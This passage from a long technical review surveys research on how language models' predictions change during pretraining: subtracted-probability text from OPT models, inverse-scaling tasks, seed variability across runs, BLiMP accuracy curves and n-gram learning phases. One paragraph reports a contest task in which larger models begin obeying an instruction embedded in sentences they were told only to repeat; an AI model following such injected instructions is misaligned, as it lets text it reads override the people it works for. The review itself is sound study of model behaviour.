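| purple | 0.010 | 0.001 | +0.009 | 0.032 | 10 |

Both models give "bad" the highest probability of any word, but the large model gives it a higher probability than the small one does, so subtraction removes "bad". "Great" is then the most likely choice, with a perplexity of 2.6 under the small model and 8.3 under the large one. The procedure adds the chosen word to the text and repeats.

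The last column shows how dividing the two models' probabilities differs from subtracting them. "Purple" has the highest ratio, although both models give it a very low probability. Contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues developed around the same time to improve generated text, uses ratios, so it needs an extra rule to exclude implausible words. Subtraction keeps such words rare without an extra rule, but it also leaves out disagreements about improbable words, even when one model gives them many times the probability that the other does.

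Xia and colleagues used the fully trained models with 125 million and 30 billion parameters. They started from the first five tokens of validation documents and generated 50 more, either always taking the most likely token (greedy search) or drawing at random from the most likely few (nucleus sampling). Texts of 100 and 500 tokens gave similar results.

### Perplexity across sizes and during training

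The perplexity of the subtracted text rose with size across the OPT models, including those with 1.3, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, which were not used to generate it. It also rose with size in GPT-Neo, a separate model family trained on the Pile. The perplexity of text generated by the 125-million-parameter model alone rose only modestly. Text from the 30-billion-parameter model alone became more likely with size, as human writing did, and so did text from the reverse subtraction.

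Xia and colleagues then scored the subtracted text with the earlier checkpoints. Its perplexity fell during training in the 125-million-parameter model, fell and then rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and rose in the larger models. The pattern in the 1.3-billion-parameter model is the opposite of the rise and fall described above for selected tokens of human text.

They conclude that training at first makes such text more likely under all models, and later makes it less likely under the larger ones. For models above 1.3 billion parameters, the initial improvement is inferred, because the checkpoints begin too late to show it. By its first checkpoint, the 13-billion model had used nearly three times as much compute as the 125-million model used in its whole run. The inference is safe, though, because an untrained model gives every token a perplexity of around 50,000, so almost any training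 on English will lower the perplexity of grammatical sentences. The 1.3-billion model is more informative, because the same text became more likely and then less likely within a single run.

The samples are mostly grammatical but make little sense. Given the prompt "Fortunately, the day wasn't all", greedy search on the subtracted probabilities produced "that great. The sun was setting and the sun was falling." The narrator then wakes her husband and discovers that she is still asleep. The 30-billion-parameter model alone continued the prompt with "bad", then repeated that the narrator saw friends and family until the text ended.

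### What the subtraction guarantees

The procedure guarantees part of this result. It keeps only tokens that have a higher probability under the 125-million-parameter model than under the 30-billion-parameter one, so the small model has the lower perplexity on every subtracted text, whatever the models have learned. The same procedure would also produce a gap between two models of the same size with different initial weights.

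A gap can appear even without subtraction. On average, a model gives text sampled from its own full distribution a higher log probability than any other model does. The average difference is the KL divergence between the two models, which is never negative. Greedy search and nucleus sampling change the distribution, so this guarantee doesn't hold exactly for the text that Xia and colleagues generated from the small model alone. Still, a small model's advantage on its own text isn't evidence of a special kind of knowledge.

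The models of other sizes also lined up by size, which suggests a difference that grows steadily with scale. They would have had no reason to do so if the 125-million- and 30-billion-parameter models had differed only through accidents of their two training runs. GPT-Neo's agreement is further evidence, because GPT-Neo was not used to choose any of the tokens. This agreement rules out a quirk of the OPT runs. Xia and colleagues go too far in taking it as proof that the texts reflect universal properties and not artifacts of the models or the data, because OPT's training corpus included parts of the Pile, on which GPT-Neo was trained.

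The same order could also arise because larger models tend to put more probability on the likeliest continuation, which leaves less for the alternatives. Subtraction removes the tokens on which the large model is more confident, so the text consists of second or lower-ranked choices. Larger models might find any such text less likely, whether or not it is implausible. One could test this on sensible human sentences in which the writer repeatedly chose a word other than the expected one.

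### Do small models "halt"?

According to Xia and colleagues, small models stop at a "suboptimal distribution" that larger ones eventually leave. The 125-million-parameter model does predict worse on average than the larger models, but its falling perplexity on this text is weak evidence that it stopped at a stage they passed through. Xia and colleagues generated the text from that model's final checkpoint, so the selection effect described earlier would tend to make perplexity fall towards the end of training even if the model's predictions were only drifting.

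Xia and colleagues plotted perplexity on the generated texts against validation perplexity. At equal validation perplexity, models of different sizes diverged on text from both subtractions, though they largely agreed on text generated from either model alone or from the sum of the two. Xia and colleagues acknowledge the divergence as an exception to their finding that models with equal perplexity behave alike. It also suggests that larger models don't pass through the small model's final state, since they would then give the text about the same perplexity as the small model when their overall loss equaled its own.

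Selection may also account for part of the divergence, because the text exaggerates whatever was peculiar to one run of the 125-million-parameter model. As with the rising tokens, a second run at the same size would show whether small models in general assign this text a higher likelihood than large ones do. It is also unclear whether the 125-million-parameter model's curve had flattened for good or would eventually have turned upward like that of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, because nobody continued the run.

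### Is the text hallucinated?

In their abstract, Xia and colleagues describe the text as grammatical sequences that contain "hallucinations", the usual term for false or invented statements by a language model. They based this on reading samples and did not check claims or count errors. In the appendix, they say only that the greedy samples sometimes contain hallucinations. They measured quality with MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text but does not test whether the generated text is true.

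Some samples suggest missing knowledge. One prompt mentions Lisbeth Salander, the heroine of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*. The 30-billion-parameter model's greedy continuation names the title, while the subtracted text describes her as a blonde called Lisba who wears a wig on Instagram. But text that larger models find *more* likely also contains falsehoods. A sample from the reverse subtraction says the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and David Eagleman wrote *The Brain: The Story of You* together, though Eagleman wrote it alone. "Implausible" describes the difference better than "hallucinated" because many of the samples are short stories that make no factual claims.

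Xia and colleagues also infer that small models are already very capable linguistically, and that scale mainly adds other kinds of knowledge. The greedy samples partly support this, because subtraction would have selected ungrammatical words if the small model often gave them much more probability than the large one did. However, subtraction would miss a large number of rare mistakes, each with a tiny probability, for the same reason that it rarely picks "purple". The randomly sampled text is less grammatical, and includes the phrase "I was able fix my old".

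### Prompts on which larger models do worse

Other researchers had found tasks on which larger models do worse, and they did not use a model to write the text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest for such tasks, which received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. In Memo Trap, one of the winners, the model must write a quote ending in the word "heavy", starting from "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models are more likely to continue with "fonder".

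Michaelov and Bergen (*Emergent Inabilities?*, 2023) tested whether this also happens during training. They evaluated eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between 4 and 300 billion tokens. The tasks were ten of the contest winners and two versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On five of the twelve tasks, including Memo Trap and both versions of TruthfulQA, accuracy fell during training, and faster in larger models. On three more, accuracy may have declined, but only in the largest model or models. One of these three tasks is to repeat a sentence with its typing errors intact, and the 12-billion-parameter model had been among the best at it before getting worse.

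These results resemble the diverging curves on the subtracted text, but the measure is different. Michaelov and Bergen counted how often the right option was more probable than the wrong ones, so accuracy can fall even if the right option is becoming more likely. Inverse scaling is easy to produce with such a measure. McKenzie and colleagues point out that simple true-or-false questions with the labels swapped would almost certainly show it, which is why they had people check the contest answers. Michaelov and Bergen also chose tasks already known to get worse with size, and they had one run of each model.

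Only one winning task used the loss on a fixed text directly. Its prompt contains an instruction to repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, and the last sentence contains one. In most model families McKenzie and colleagues tested, the loss on the correct answer fell as training compute increased to about 10²¹ FLOPs, then rose. They suggest that small models cannot do the task, medium-sized ones copy the pattern of the examples, and large ones begin to follow the inserted instruction.

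Some of these trends reversed in still larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance eventually improved again on six of the eleven winning tasks, and that all eleven became U-shaped or flat when the prompt included one worked example. That makes sense for a task with a right answer, which a more capable model may eventually give. The subtracted text offers no similar reason to expect a recovery. People rarely write such prose, so a model that predicts human writing better should keep giving it a low probability.

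Ordinary, true text can also become less likely as models get larger. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) compares specific statements with broader ones that follow from them, in the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families. On average, larger models gave the broader statements lower probability. The probability of the specific statements rose with size in Gemma-3 and Qwen3 and stayed about the same in Llama-3. As a hypothetical example, a larger model that gives "dog" more probability as the next word in a sentence about a beagle has less left for "animal".

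### Looking for reversals in ordinary text

These prompts were all written to expose a weakness, so they reveal little about how often reversals occur in ordinary writing. Magnusson and colleagues looked for reversals in Paloma by comparing the Pythia models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model had the lower perplexity in every domain. They then averaged the loss separately for each string in the vocabulary. The share of strings on which the smaller model had the lower average loss ranged from 8.5% in a collection of popular websites to 32.1% in a collection of tweets.

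Most of these strings were rare, and chance must explain some of them. If a string occurs only five times, one or two odd contexts can decide which model has the lower average loss. But the smaller model also did better on around 10% of the most common strings. In a corpus of English from several countries, it had the lower loss on the word "I", which occurred 14,703 times. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a difference across so many occurrences, though random differences between the two training runs could.

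The smaller model came to assign these strings higher likelihood than the larger one in different ways. On "Boat" in one web corpus, it was ahead from the start of training. On "schedule" in another source, the smaller model stayed level while the larger one got worse, and on "exchanged" the larger model stayed level while the smaller one improved. On "BR" in C4, the smaller model improved while the larger one got worse, as on Xia and colleagues' subtracted text. Magnusson and colleagues picked these examples for their large gaps and required only five occurrences of each string, so the examples don't show how common each pattern is.

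Grouping words by vocabulary string is crude, because "I" in a diary has little in common with "I" in a list of Roman numerals. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) instead searched for groups of words in similar contexts. They took about 80 million words from Dolma, an open collection of training text, and represented each word by 770 numbers. A separate model produced 768 of these to describe the word in its context. The other two were the probabilities that the two models being compared assigned to the word. Tjuatja and Neubig weighted these two heavily so that they would affect the grouping.

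They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each list of numbers from a few of 3,000 learned features. For each feature, they collected up to 50 of the words that activated it most strongly. They kept this group of words if the median gap between the two models was above 0.1 in probability or 1 in log probability. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labeled the groups, and Tjuatja and Neubig corrected or discarded bad labels.

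The comparisons by size used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2. In both families the larger model had the lower perplexity per word, about 8.8 compared with 9.8 or 9.9 for the smaller one. In each family, the search still found five groups on which the smaller model did better and eight on which the larger one did.

Three of the five Llama groups were tab characters in stories. In the most extreme of these, the median gap in probability was 0.999, so the smaller model gave the tab a probability near 1 and the larger model gave it one near 0. The other two groups were common idioms in casual writing and references to military events or people. In OLMo, four of the five groups had identical scores and almost the same label, all concerning notes about original illustrations in HTML files. The fifth was file extensions for compressed archives. The larger models did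 better on dialect and unusual spelling, such as "wood" for "would", and on the formatting of old records and bibliographies.

The idiom result is hard to reconcile with Memo Trap, where larger models were more likely to repeat a familiar phrase. But the smaller Llama model predicted only about three quarters of the words in the idiom group better, so the difference may not be general. None of the groups resembled the implausible prose from the subtraction, but a search of existing documents can only find reversals in text that somebody has written.

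Tjuatja and Neubig also found that the groups varied with the autoencoder's random starting weights, though groups with large gaps tended to reappear, as did the tabs. The method finds words that share a recognizable context and a large gap, so it would miss reversals scattered over unrelated words, like many of those in Paloma. The number of groups therefore doesn't measure how much of ordinary text a smaller model predicts better than a larger one.

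## One million token curves from five training runs

A token's surprisal may rise halfway through training because of the token and its context, or because of chance differences between runs, such as the initial weights or the order of the training text. A single run of each model size can't show which. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023; published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2024), Chang, Tu and Bergen therefore trained a small model five times and compared the curves of a million tokens. They found that most of a token's curve recurs from run to run. They also argue that models can learn some abilities only after others, but the curves are weaker evidence for this.

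### Five runs and five measures

The model has 124 million parameters and the architecture of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its training text was 5.1 billion tokens of English web pages, split into sequences of 128 tokens. Each run had different initial weights and a different shuffle of the same text. Each lasted a million steps of 256 sequences, or 33 billion tokens, which is a little over six passes through the text.

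Chang and colleagues saved 222 checkpoints per run, widening the gap between them from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end. Their formula puts half of the checkpoints in the first 60,000 steps. They then tracked ten tokens from each of 100,000 sequences that the models had not trained on.

Single-token curves are jagged, so they fitted each one with a smoother curve of 25 straight segments, using the logarithm of the training step as the horizontal axis. They computed five measures, the first two from the raw surprisals and the others from the fitted curves:

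- **Final surprisal** is the mean surprisal over the last quarter of training.
- **Variability across steps** is the standard deviation of surprisal over the same quarter.
- **Age of acquisition** is the logarithm of the step at which the fitted curve first gets halfway from chance to its own minimum. Chance means equal probability for all 50,000 or so vocabulary entries, a surprisal of about 15.6 bits.
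- **Forgettability** is the total of all rises along the fitted curve, each measured from a low point to the next peak.
- **Variability across runs** is the average squared distance between the token's fitted curves in different runs.

Here is an invented fitted curve, with straight lines between the points:

| Training step | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
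| Surprisal (bits) | 15.6 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 3.6 |

The minimum is 3.6 bits, so the halfway level is (15.6 + 3.6)/2 = 9.6. On the logarithmic axis, the curve reaches 9.6 a third of the way from step 1,000 to step 10,000, so the age of acquisition is 3.33, or about step 2,150. The curve rises only once, from 5.6 to 8.6, so its forgettability is 3.0 bits, which the later recovery doesn't reduce.

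Age of acquisition depends on how long training lasts. If this run had stopped at step 100,000, the minimum would have been 5.6 bits and the halfway level 10.6, which the curve reaches at about step 1,470. A token can also have an early age of acquisition without being learned. If its surprisal drops from 15.6 to 15.0 bits by step 1,000 and then climbs back, the halfway level is 15.3, which the curve reaches at about step 320.

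### How closely the runs agree

For the median token, the curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. In a set of a million, about 700 other tokens would have a closer curve. This test is fairly easy to pass because most other tokens end at a different level of surprisal or start improving at a different time. A harder test would compare each token only with others of similar frequency and final surprisal.

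The separate measures were also consistent across runs, with correlations of 0.98 for final surprisal, 0.84 for age of acquisition, 0.79 for forgettability and 0.65 for variability across steps. Variability across steps may have the lowest correlation partly because only 11 checkpoints fall in the final quarter of training, too few to estimate a standard deviation well. For variability across runs, Chang and colleagues compared scores from different sets of three runs and found a correlation of 0.80. Any two of these sets share at least one run, so the scores are not fully independent.

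The correlation in forgettability between runs helps show how much selecting rising tokens distorted the OPT study. If two runs vary equally, their correlation is the average fraction of the selected tokens' extra rise in one run that recurs in the other. Here that would be about four fifths, which suggests that chance plays a fairly small part in which tokens a model gets worse on. This is only a rough guide to OPT, because Xia and colleagues selected tokens by a trend line rather than by the total of all rises.

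Chang and colleagues also found tokens whose surprisal rose and later fell. Only 269 of the million tokens were in both the top 5% for forgettability and the bottom 5% for final surprisal, but 92% of these had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits that later reversed. A model of 124 million parameters can therefore show the rise and fall that Xia and colleagues saw in larger models.

All five runs used the same corpus, architecture and learning-rate schedule. Their agreement shows that a token's curve doesn't depend much on the seed, but the curve could still change with the corpus. Each run also made six passes over the corpus, so the model may have begun to memorize its training text and get worse on unseen tokens late in every run. Memorization from repeated passes cannot explain rises during the first pass, which took about 156,000 steps.

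### Frequent tokens are learned earlier

To find out which tokens models learn early and keep, Chang and colleagues fitted linear regressions to each measure, averaged over the five runs. They started with the token's frequency in the training text and added other features one at a time. The second feature was the token's probability under a 5-gram model, which is based on how often the token followed the same four preceding tokens. Frequent tokens also tend to have high 5-gram probabilities, so the researchers first removed the part of this probability that frequency could predict. The third feature was the length of the context.

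The table gives the percentage of variance that frequency explained, the percentage points that the next two features added, and the total for all six.

| Measure | Frequency | 5-gram probability | Context length | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 26.8 | +32.5 | +0.7 | 61.2 |
| Variability across steps | 24.8 | +5.0 | +0.5 | 31.5 |
| Age of acquisition | 76.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 78.1 |
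| Forgettability | 8.3 | +14.9 | +0.2 | 27.2 |
| Variability across runs | 19.5 | +4.2 | +0.5 | 28.1 |

Models learned frequent tokens earlier, predicted them better and forgot them less. Frequency alone accounts for three quarters of the variation in age of acquisition but very little of the variation in forgettability. 5-gram probability matters more for forgettability, so models still easily forget a common token in an unusual context.

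Tokens with a higher 5-gram probability had slightly later ages of acquisition, which seems backwards. The weakness in the measure described above explains this. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were in both the lowest 1% for 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% for age of acquisition. For 96% of them, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5%, so the models had not learned these tokens at all.

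Longer contexts were associated with lower final surprisal, but also with later acquisition, more forgetting and more variability. Chang and colleagues suggest that predictions from a very specific context generalize less well, and they point out that people now use models with much longer contexts. But the effects are under one percentage point, and no context in the study was longer than 128 tokens, so it provides little evidence about long documents or conversations.

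The other three features were the frequency of the words in the context, the variety of contexts in which the token occurs, and the token's part of speech together with its position within a word. The later pieces of split words had low surprisal at the end of training, but models forgot them more than they forgot whole words, and their learning curves varied more between runs.

Much of what makes a token easy to forget remains unexplained. Single runs correlate at 0.79, so about 95% of the variation in the five-run average should be common to all runs ((5 × 0.79) / (1 + 4 × 0.79)). The six features explain only 27%, which leaves roughly two thirds of the variation reproducible but unexplained by these regressions. Xia and colleagues had similar difficulty finding what OPT's rising tokens have in common.

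### More seeds and larger models

The largest public set of repeated runs is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It adds 45 runs to the Pythia family, making ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues studied test accuracy and the models' internal representations instead of token curves, and found that training mostly followed the same course regardless of the seed.

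The exceptions were two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, in which the training loss spiked and final accuracy was unusually low. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) also singles out these two runs, because their final checkpoints' predictions are far from those of the other runs. On these figures, a single training run at this size would have a one-in-five chance of being unusual.

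Even ordinary runs with similar accuracy can choose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 from about step 10,000. If a question has four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all runs began by choosing the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

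*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares probabilities directly, using five of these runs per size and 4,662 tokens of held-out text. At each position, it measures the KL divergence between two runs, which depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the actual one. The runs became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning overall word frequencies. They then diverged until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, even though their loss kept falling.

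After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they started. On rare tokens, trained models differed more than untrained ones, which give every token nearly the same probability. The models agreed more on frequent tokens, as in the five-run study, and on function words. Chang and colleagues, however, found that models tended to learn function words less stably after controlling for frequency and the other features.

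These results look less reassuring than the correlations that Chang and colleagues report. From step 1,000 onward, the surprisals of the million tokens correlated above 0.95 between any two of their runs. Fehlauer and colleagues object that correlation can hide real differences in the predictions. Suppose that surprisal varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 4 bits, and that each run adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits. The correlation between two runs is then 16/16.36, or 0.98. But the runs typically differ by 0.85 bits on a token, so one gives it 1.8 times the probability that the other does. Training runs can therefore reproduce the broad course of a token's curve without reproducing its exact probability.

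Chang and colleagues changed the initial weights and the data order together, so their runs can't show which matters more. The two seem to affect the average loss about equally. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five runs when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. With five runs each, these figures are indistinguishable. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used Pythia runs that differ in only one of the two to study which kinds of training text contribute most at each stage. The pattern was very consistent across initial weights and may have varied somewhat more with data order.

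*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* compares token curves across three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different seeds, the largest model in such a comparison. The loss on the same tokens drops at similar times in all three runs. This extends the result to a model twelve times as large, but only for a few representative tokens. The paper gives no figure for agreement over the whole set, so it is unknown whether 99.93% would hold at that size.

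### Grammatical tests behind a smooth average

Averages can also hide individual curves when researchers measure abilities instead of tokens. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024, *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*) tracked ten models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a lower perplexity. BLiMP has 67 tests in 12 groups, such as subject-verb agreement.

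Four of the models were small ones that Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained themselves, with 3 or 11 million parameters. The other six were Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion. They tested each at 19 checkpoints and sorted the accuracy curves by eye, with the help of fitted polynomials. For the Pythia models, the 402 curves divided as follows:

- 46% rose quickly and then levelled off, roughly like a power law.
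- 15% stayed flat throughout.
- 13% were S-shaped, with a late, rapid rise.
- 4% were U-shaped, with a dip before the final improvement.
- 22% were what Bunzeck and Zarrieß call ill-behaved. They swung up and down without settling, or ended below an earlier peak.

In the small models, 27% of the curves were ill-behaved and 12% were U-shaped. Nearly half of the curves of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model were S-shaped, and none followed a power law. In Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, more than half of the curves followed a power law and none were S-shaped, but 15 to 20% were still ill-behaved.

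The largest model's curves looked mostly smooth when averaged over each group, but within some groups one test improved while another got worse, and their curves were almost mirror images. This can happen if, for example, a model starts to favor plural verbs everywhere. It will do better on sentences with plural subjects and worse on those with singular ones, and the average will barely move. Nearly every model did well from the start on one test, which always pairs a sentence containing a word like "her" with one containing "herself". Words like "her" are far more common in English, so the curve may be flat simply because word frequency is enough to pass.

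Each model had only one training run, so some of the erratic curves may be due to chance. Others probably aren't, since Choshen and colleagues reported in 2022 that accuracy on some BLiMP tests falls during training whatever the initial weights.

### Does learning one thing depend on another?

Chang and colleagues infer from the reproducible curves that a model must acquire some abilities, or at least reach a certain stage, before it can acquire certain others. The training text is in random order, so the model trains on the same mixture throughout training. Sudden changes occur at similar steps in runs with different orders, so no particular batch of text can be the cause. Just before a sudden change, the model must therefore differ from its initial state in some way that makes the change possible.

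The second, weaker version is hard to dispute, but it doesn't require one ability to build on another. A tiny network could have just two weights, both close to zero at the start, and predict their product. The update to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the loss stays nearly flat until both have grown, then drops suddenly. The drop happens at the same step in every run with similar starting weights, although the network has only one thing to learn.

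A fixed order also doesn't show that learning one pattern depends on learning another. If one pattern is ten times as common in the training text as another, models will usually learn it first even if the two are unrelated. Frequency explains 76% of the variation in age of acquisition, which fits this simpler account well. Chang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Evanson and colleagues in which models acquired grammatical abilities in a similar order, but most of the abilities improved in parallel from the beginning of training.

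The drops may also have coincided partly because the runs shared a training schedule. In all five, the learning rate rose for the first 10,000 steps and then declined. This can't be the only reason, because the drops also coincided in the runs with 1.5 billion parameters, where the rate stayed constant after its initial rise.

Reproducible rises in a token's loss are better evidence that abilities affect one another. The mixture of training text never changes, so when a model gets worse on a token early in training, something else it has learned has probably altered that prediction. However, this interference doesn't show that one ability is a prerequisite for the other.

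Liu and colleagues tested dependence more directly, using tasks that combine simpler ones, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals. They recorded when each task first passed a fixed accuracy. The order was similar across models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task came no earlier than its parts. In 19 it came before one of them, and in 3 before both. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with a strict requirement that the parts come first. The 54 cases are only moderate evidence for such a requirement, because combined tasks are harder and would tend to come later anyway.

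Agreement between models also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues defined success relative to each model's own best performance. Age of acquisition is relative in the same way, which matters little for five runs of one model but could distort a comparison of model sizes.

Changing the training text would be a stronger test. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) did this for models from 14 to 410 million parameters by sorting the text instead of shuffling it. Sorting by the variety of verbs raised final accuracy on one BLiMP test, about questions with "wh-" words, by around 9 percentage points on average, though not at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency put code and templates early and lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers (such as "at least") by about 14 points. So text order can affect particular abilities, at least when the orders differ more than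 two random shuffles do. But sorting moves the examples of many abilities at once, so it can't show that one ability depends on another. To show that, researchers would have to withhold or delay the text that teaches the first ability and check whether the second is late as well.

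## From word frequency to longer word sequences during training

A language model first learns how often each word occurs, and then which words follow one another in longer and longer sequences. The five-run study found this order in its one small model. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, later found it in every model they tested, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Size matters more later in training, when larger models' predictions move further away from short-sequence statistics and the models get better at predicting rare words. They may come to predict those words better than people can, which would explain why their surprisals fit human reading times less well.

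### The models and the test words

Michaelov and colleagues scored the same words with 1,418 checkpoints. Most come from Pythia models of ten sizes, including the repeated runs described earlier. Others come from open copies of GPT-2 with 117 and 345 million parameters, four runs of each.

To compare architectures, they also trained 18 models of 130 to 169 million parameters. Six are transformers, the usual architecture, which has access to every earlier token. The other twelve use Mamba or RWKV, two architectures that keep a summary of the text and update it with each token. They trained all 18 on about 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The GPT-2 copies used the same corpus, while Pythia used the Pile.

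The main test set has 77,999 words, each from a different sentence in a web crawl called FineWeb. Every word is at least the fifth in its sentence, and the models saw only the words before it in that sentence. Michaelov and colleagues removed sentences that occurred in either training corpus. They kept only words that form a single token in every model's vocabulary, which excludes many rare words. They also removed sentences with a capital letter after the first word, which excludes nearly all names.

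### Counting n-grams and measuring similarity

An n-gram model estimates a word's probability as the fraction of times the previous n − 1 words were followed by that word in the corpus. A unigram model (n = 1) uses no previous words, so its estimate is the word's share of the corpus.

Long sequences often never occur in the corpus, so the method needs a fallback. Michaelov and colleagues used one called Stupid Backoff, which drops the earliest word of the context and multiplies the result by 0.4, repeating this until it finds a match. Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the coffee into the" and continues with "mug", in a corpus of 8 billion words with these invented counts:

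- "mug" occurs 8,000 times, so its unigram score is 8,000 / 8 billion, or 0.000001.
- "the" occurs 400 million times and "the mug" 2,000 times, which gives a 2-gram score of 0.000005.
- "coffee into the" occurs 200 times, and "mug" follows it 30 times. The 4-gram score is 0.15.
- "the coffee into the mug" never occurs, so the 5-gram score is 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.06.

The scores of all possible next words don't add up to exactly 1, but this matters little when comparing them with a model's probabilities across thousands of words.

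The third measure is how close a word's meaning is to that of its context. The program fastText represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. Michaelov and colleagues averaged the vectors of the context words and took the cosine of the angle between this average and the next word's vector. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. "Mug" would score high after "poured" and "coffee" even if nobody had ever written the phrase. Giving later words more weight produced similar results.

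They used two sets of vectors, one trained on Wikipedia and one on a general web crawl. Similarity based on the web-crawl vectors correlated with log word frequency at 0.67 to 0.69, compared with about 0.35 for the Wikipedia vectors. A measure intended to capture meaning can therefore partly reflect how common a word is.

### The order of the peaks

For each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues calculated the correlation between the model's log probabilities for the test words and each of these measures. The correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by those with 2-grams, 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams. In Pythia, the 2- and 3-gram correlations peaked at around step 1,000, after 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Each correlation fell after its peak as the model's predictions moved towards longer sequences.

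The fall depends on model size. Small models end up as close to the 5-grams as large ones, or nearly so, but they stay closer to the short n-grams than large ones do. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use longer contexts as well.

Architecture made little difference. From step 80 onward, the log probabilities of the 18 specially trained models correlated at 0.93 or higher with one another, whether or not the models shared an architecture. Models with such a high correlation could still differ greatly on single words. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small and trained only briefly, so this study doesn't show whether they would stay as similar later in training.

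These stages could help explain why the loss on some tokens rises and then falls, as with "Nations" after "United" in the earlier example. But the 2- and 3-gram peaks come much too early to account for the rises that Xia and colleagues found in OPT, which they measured only after 30 billion tokens of training.

### Where the 98% comes from

The three measures overlap, since a frequent word tends to have high n-gram scores too. To separate them, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

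log p(word) = b₀ + b₁ × unigram + b₂ × 5-gram + b₃ × similarity

Here the unigram and 5-gram values are also logarithms, and every variable is rescaled to the same spread so that the coefficients are comparable. At first b₁ rises steeply, b₃ also rises, and b₂ dips slightly below zero. Then b₁ falls and b₂ climbs, and finally all three level off. In larger models b₁ falls further and b₂ rises higher.

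The timing of these stages is less regular than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the stages earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 copies went through them before the larger one. The models trained on OpenWebText also needed fewer steps than Pythia, even though each step covered only a quarter as many tokens, so the amount of text alone doesn't determine when a stage begins. Differences in the learning rate may also affect the timing.

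According to the paper's abstract, the three measures explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions. That maximum occurs early in training, when b₁ peaks and the model does little more than reproduce word frequencies. At that point the regression explains between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then drops sharply. It levels off in models with fewer than about 500 million parameters and drops furthest in the largest Pythia models, where it still stays above 50%.

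A regression that explains half the variance in words' log probabilities can still make large errors. If those log probabilities have a standard deviation of 4 bits, its predictions are typically off by 2.8 bits, a factor of 7 in probability. A regression that explains 98% of the variance is typically off by 0.57 bits, a factor of 1.5.

### Do models compute n-grams?

A high correlation with n-gram scores doesn't show that a model calculates them. Both the model and the n-gram counts approximate how people write English, so any model that predicts well should correlate with 5-grams. Even the order of the peaks could arise without separate n-gram stages. If a model gradually moves from using word frequencies to using the whole context, its predictions may be closest to those of 2-grams first and then 3-grams, because 3-grams use more context.

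Belrose and colleagues (2024) measured the KL divergence between Pythia's predictions and those of unigram and 2-gram models, and found a similar rise and fall in agreement. This test is stricter than comparing one probability per position because it compares whole distributions, so the result makes it less likely that the early stages are only a by-product of general improvement.

The choice of test words probably makes the three measures look more successful than they would on ordinary text. The model sees only part of one sentence, so it cannot use the topic of the previous page or a character introduced there. The test also leaves out nearly all names, which often depend on this kind of information. The filtering has the opposite effect, because Michaelov and colleagues removed any sentence whose opening, up to the test word, occurred in the training corpora. A word in fifth position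 therefore never has a matching 5-gram, and its 5-gram score always comes from a shorter sequence.

They also conclude that models keep giving frequent words too much probability, because b₁ stays positive after accounting for 5-grams, but this doesn't quite follow. A 5-gram score based on a handful of occurrences is a noisy estimate, so even a perfect predictor's probability would be shifted from that score toward the word's overall frequency. One could test the claim by comparing the models' probabilities with how often frequent words appear in held-out text.

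The largest Pythia models begin to outperform smaller ones on standard tests of language and knowledge when the three measures in the regression lose the most explanatory power. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models are using more complex cues by then. If so, the n-gram stages explain the beginnings of learning well, but explain little of what a large model learns in the remaining 99% of its training.

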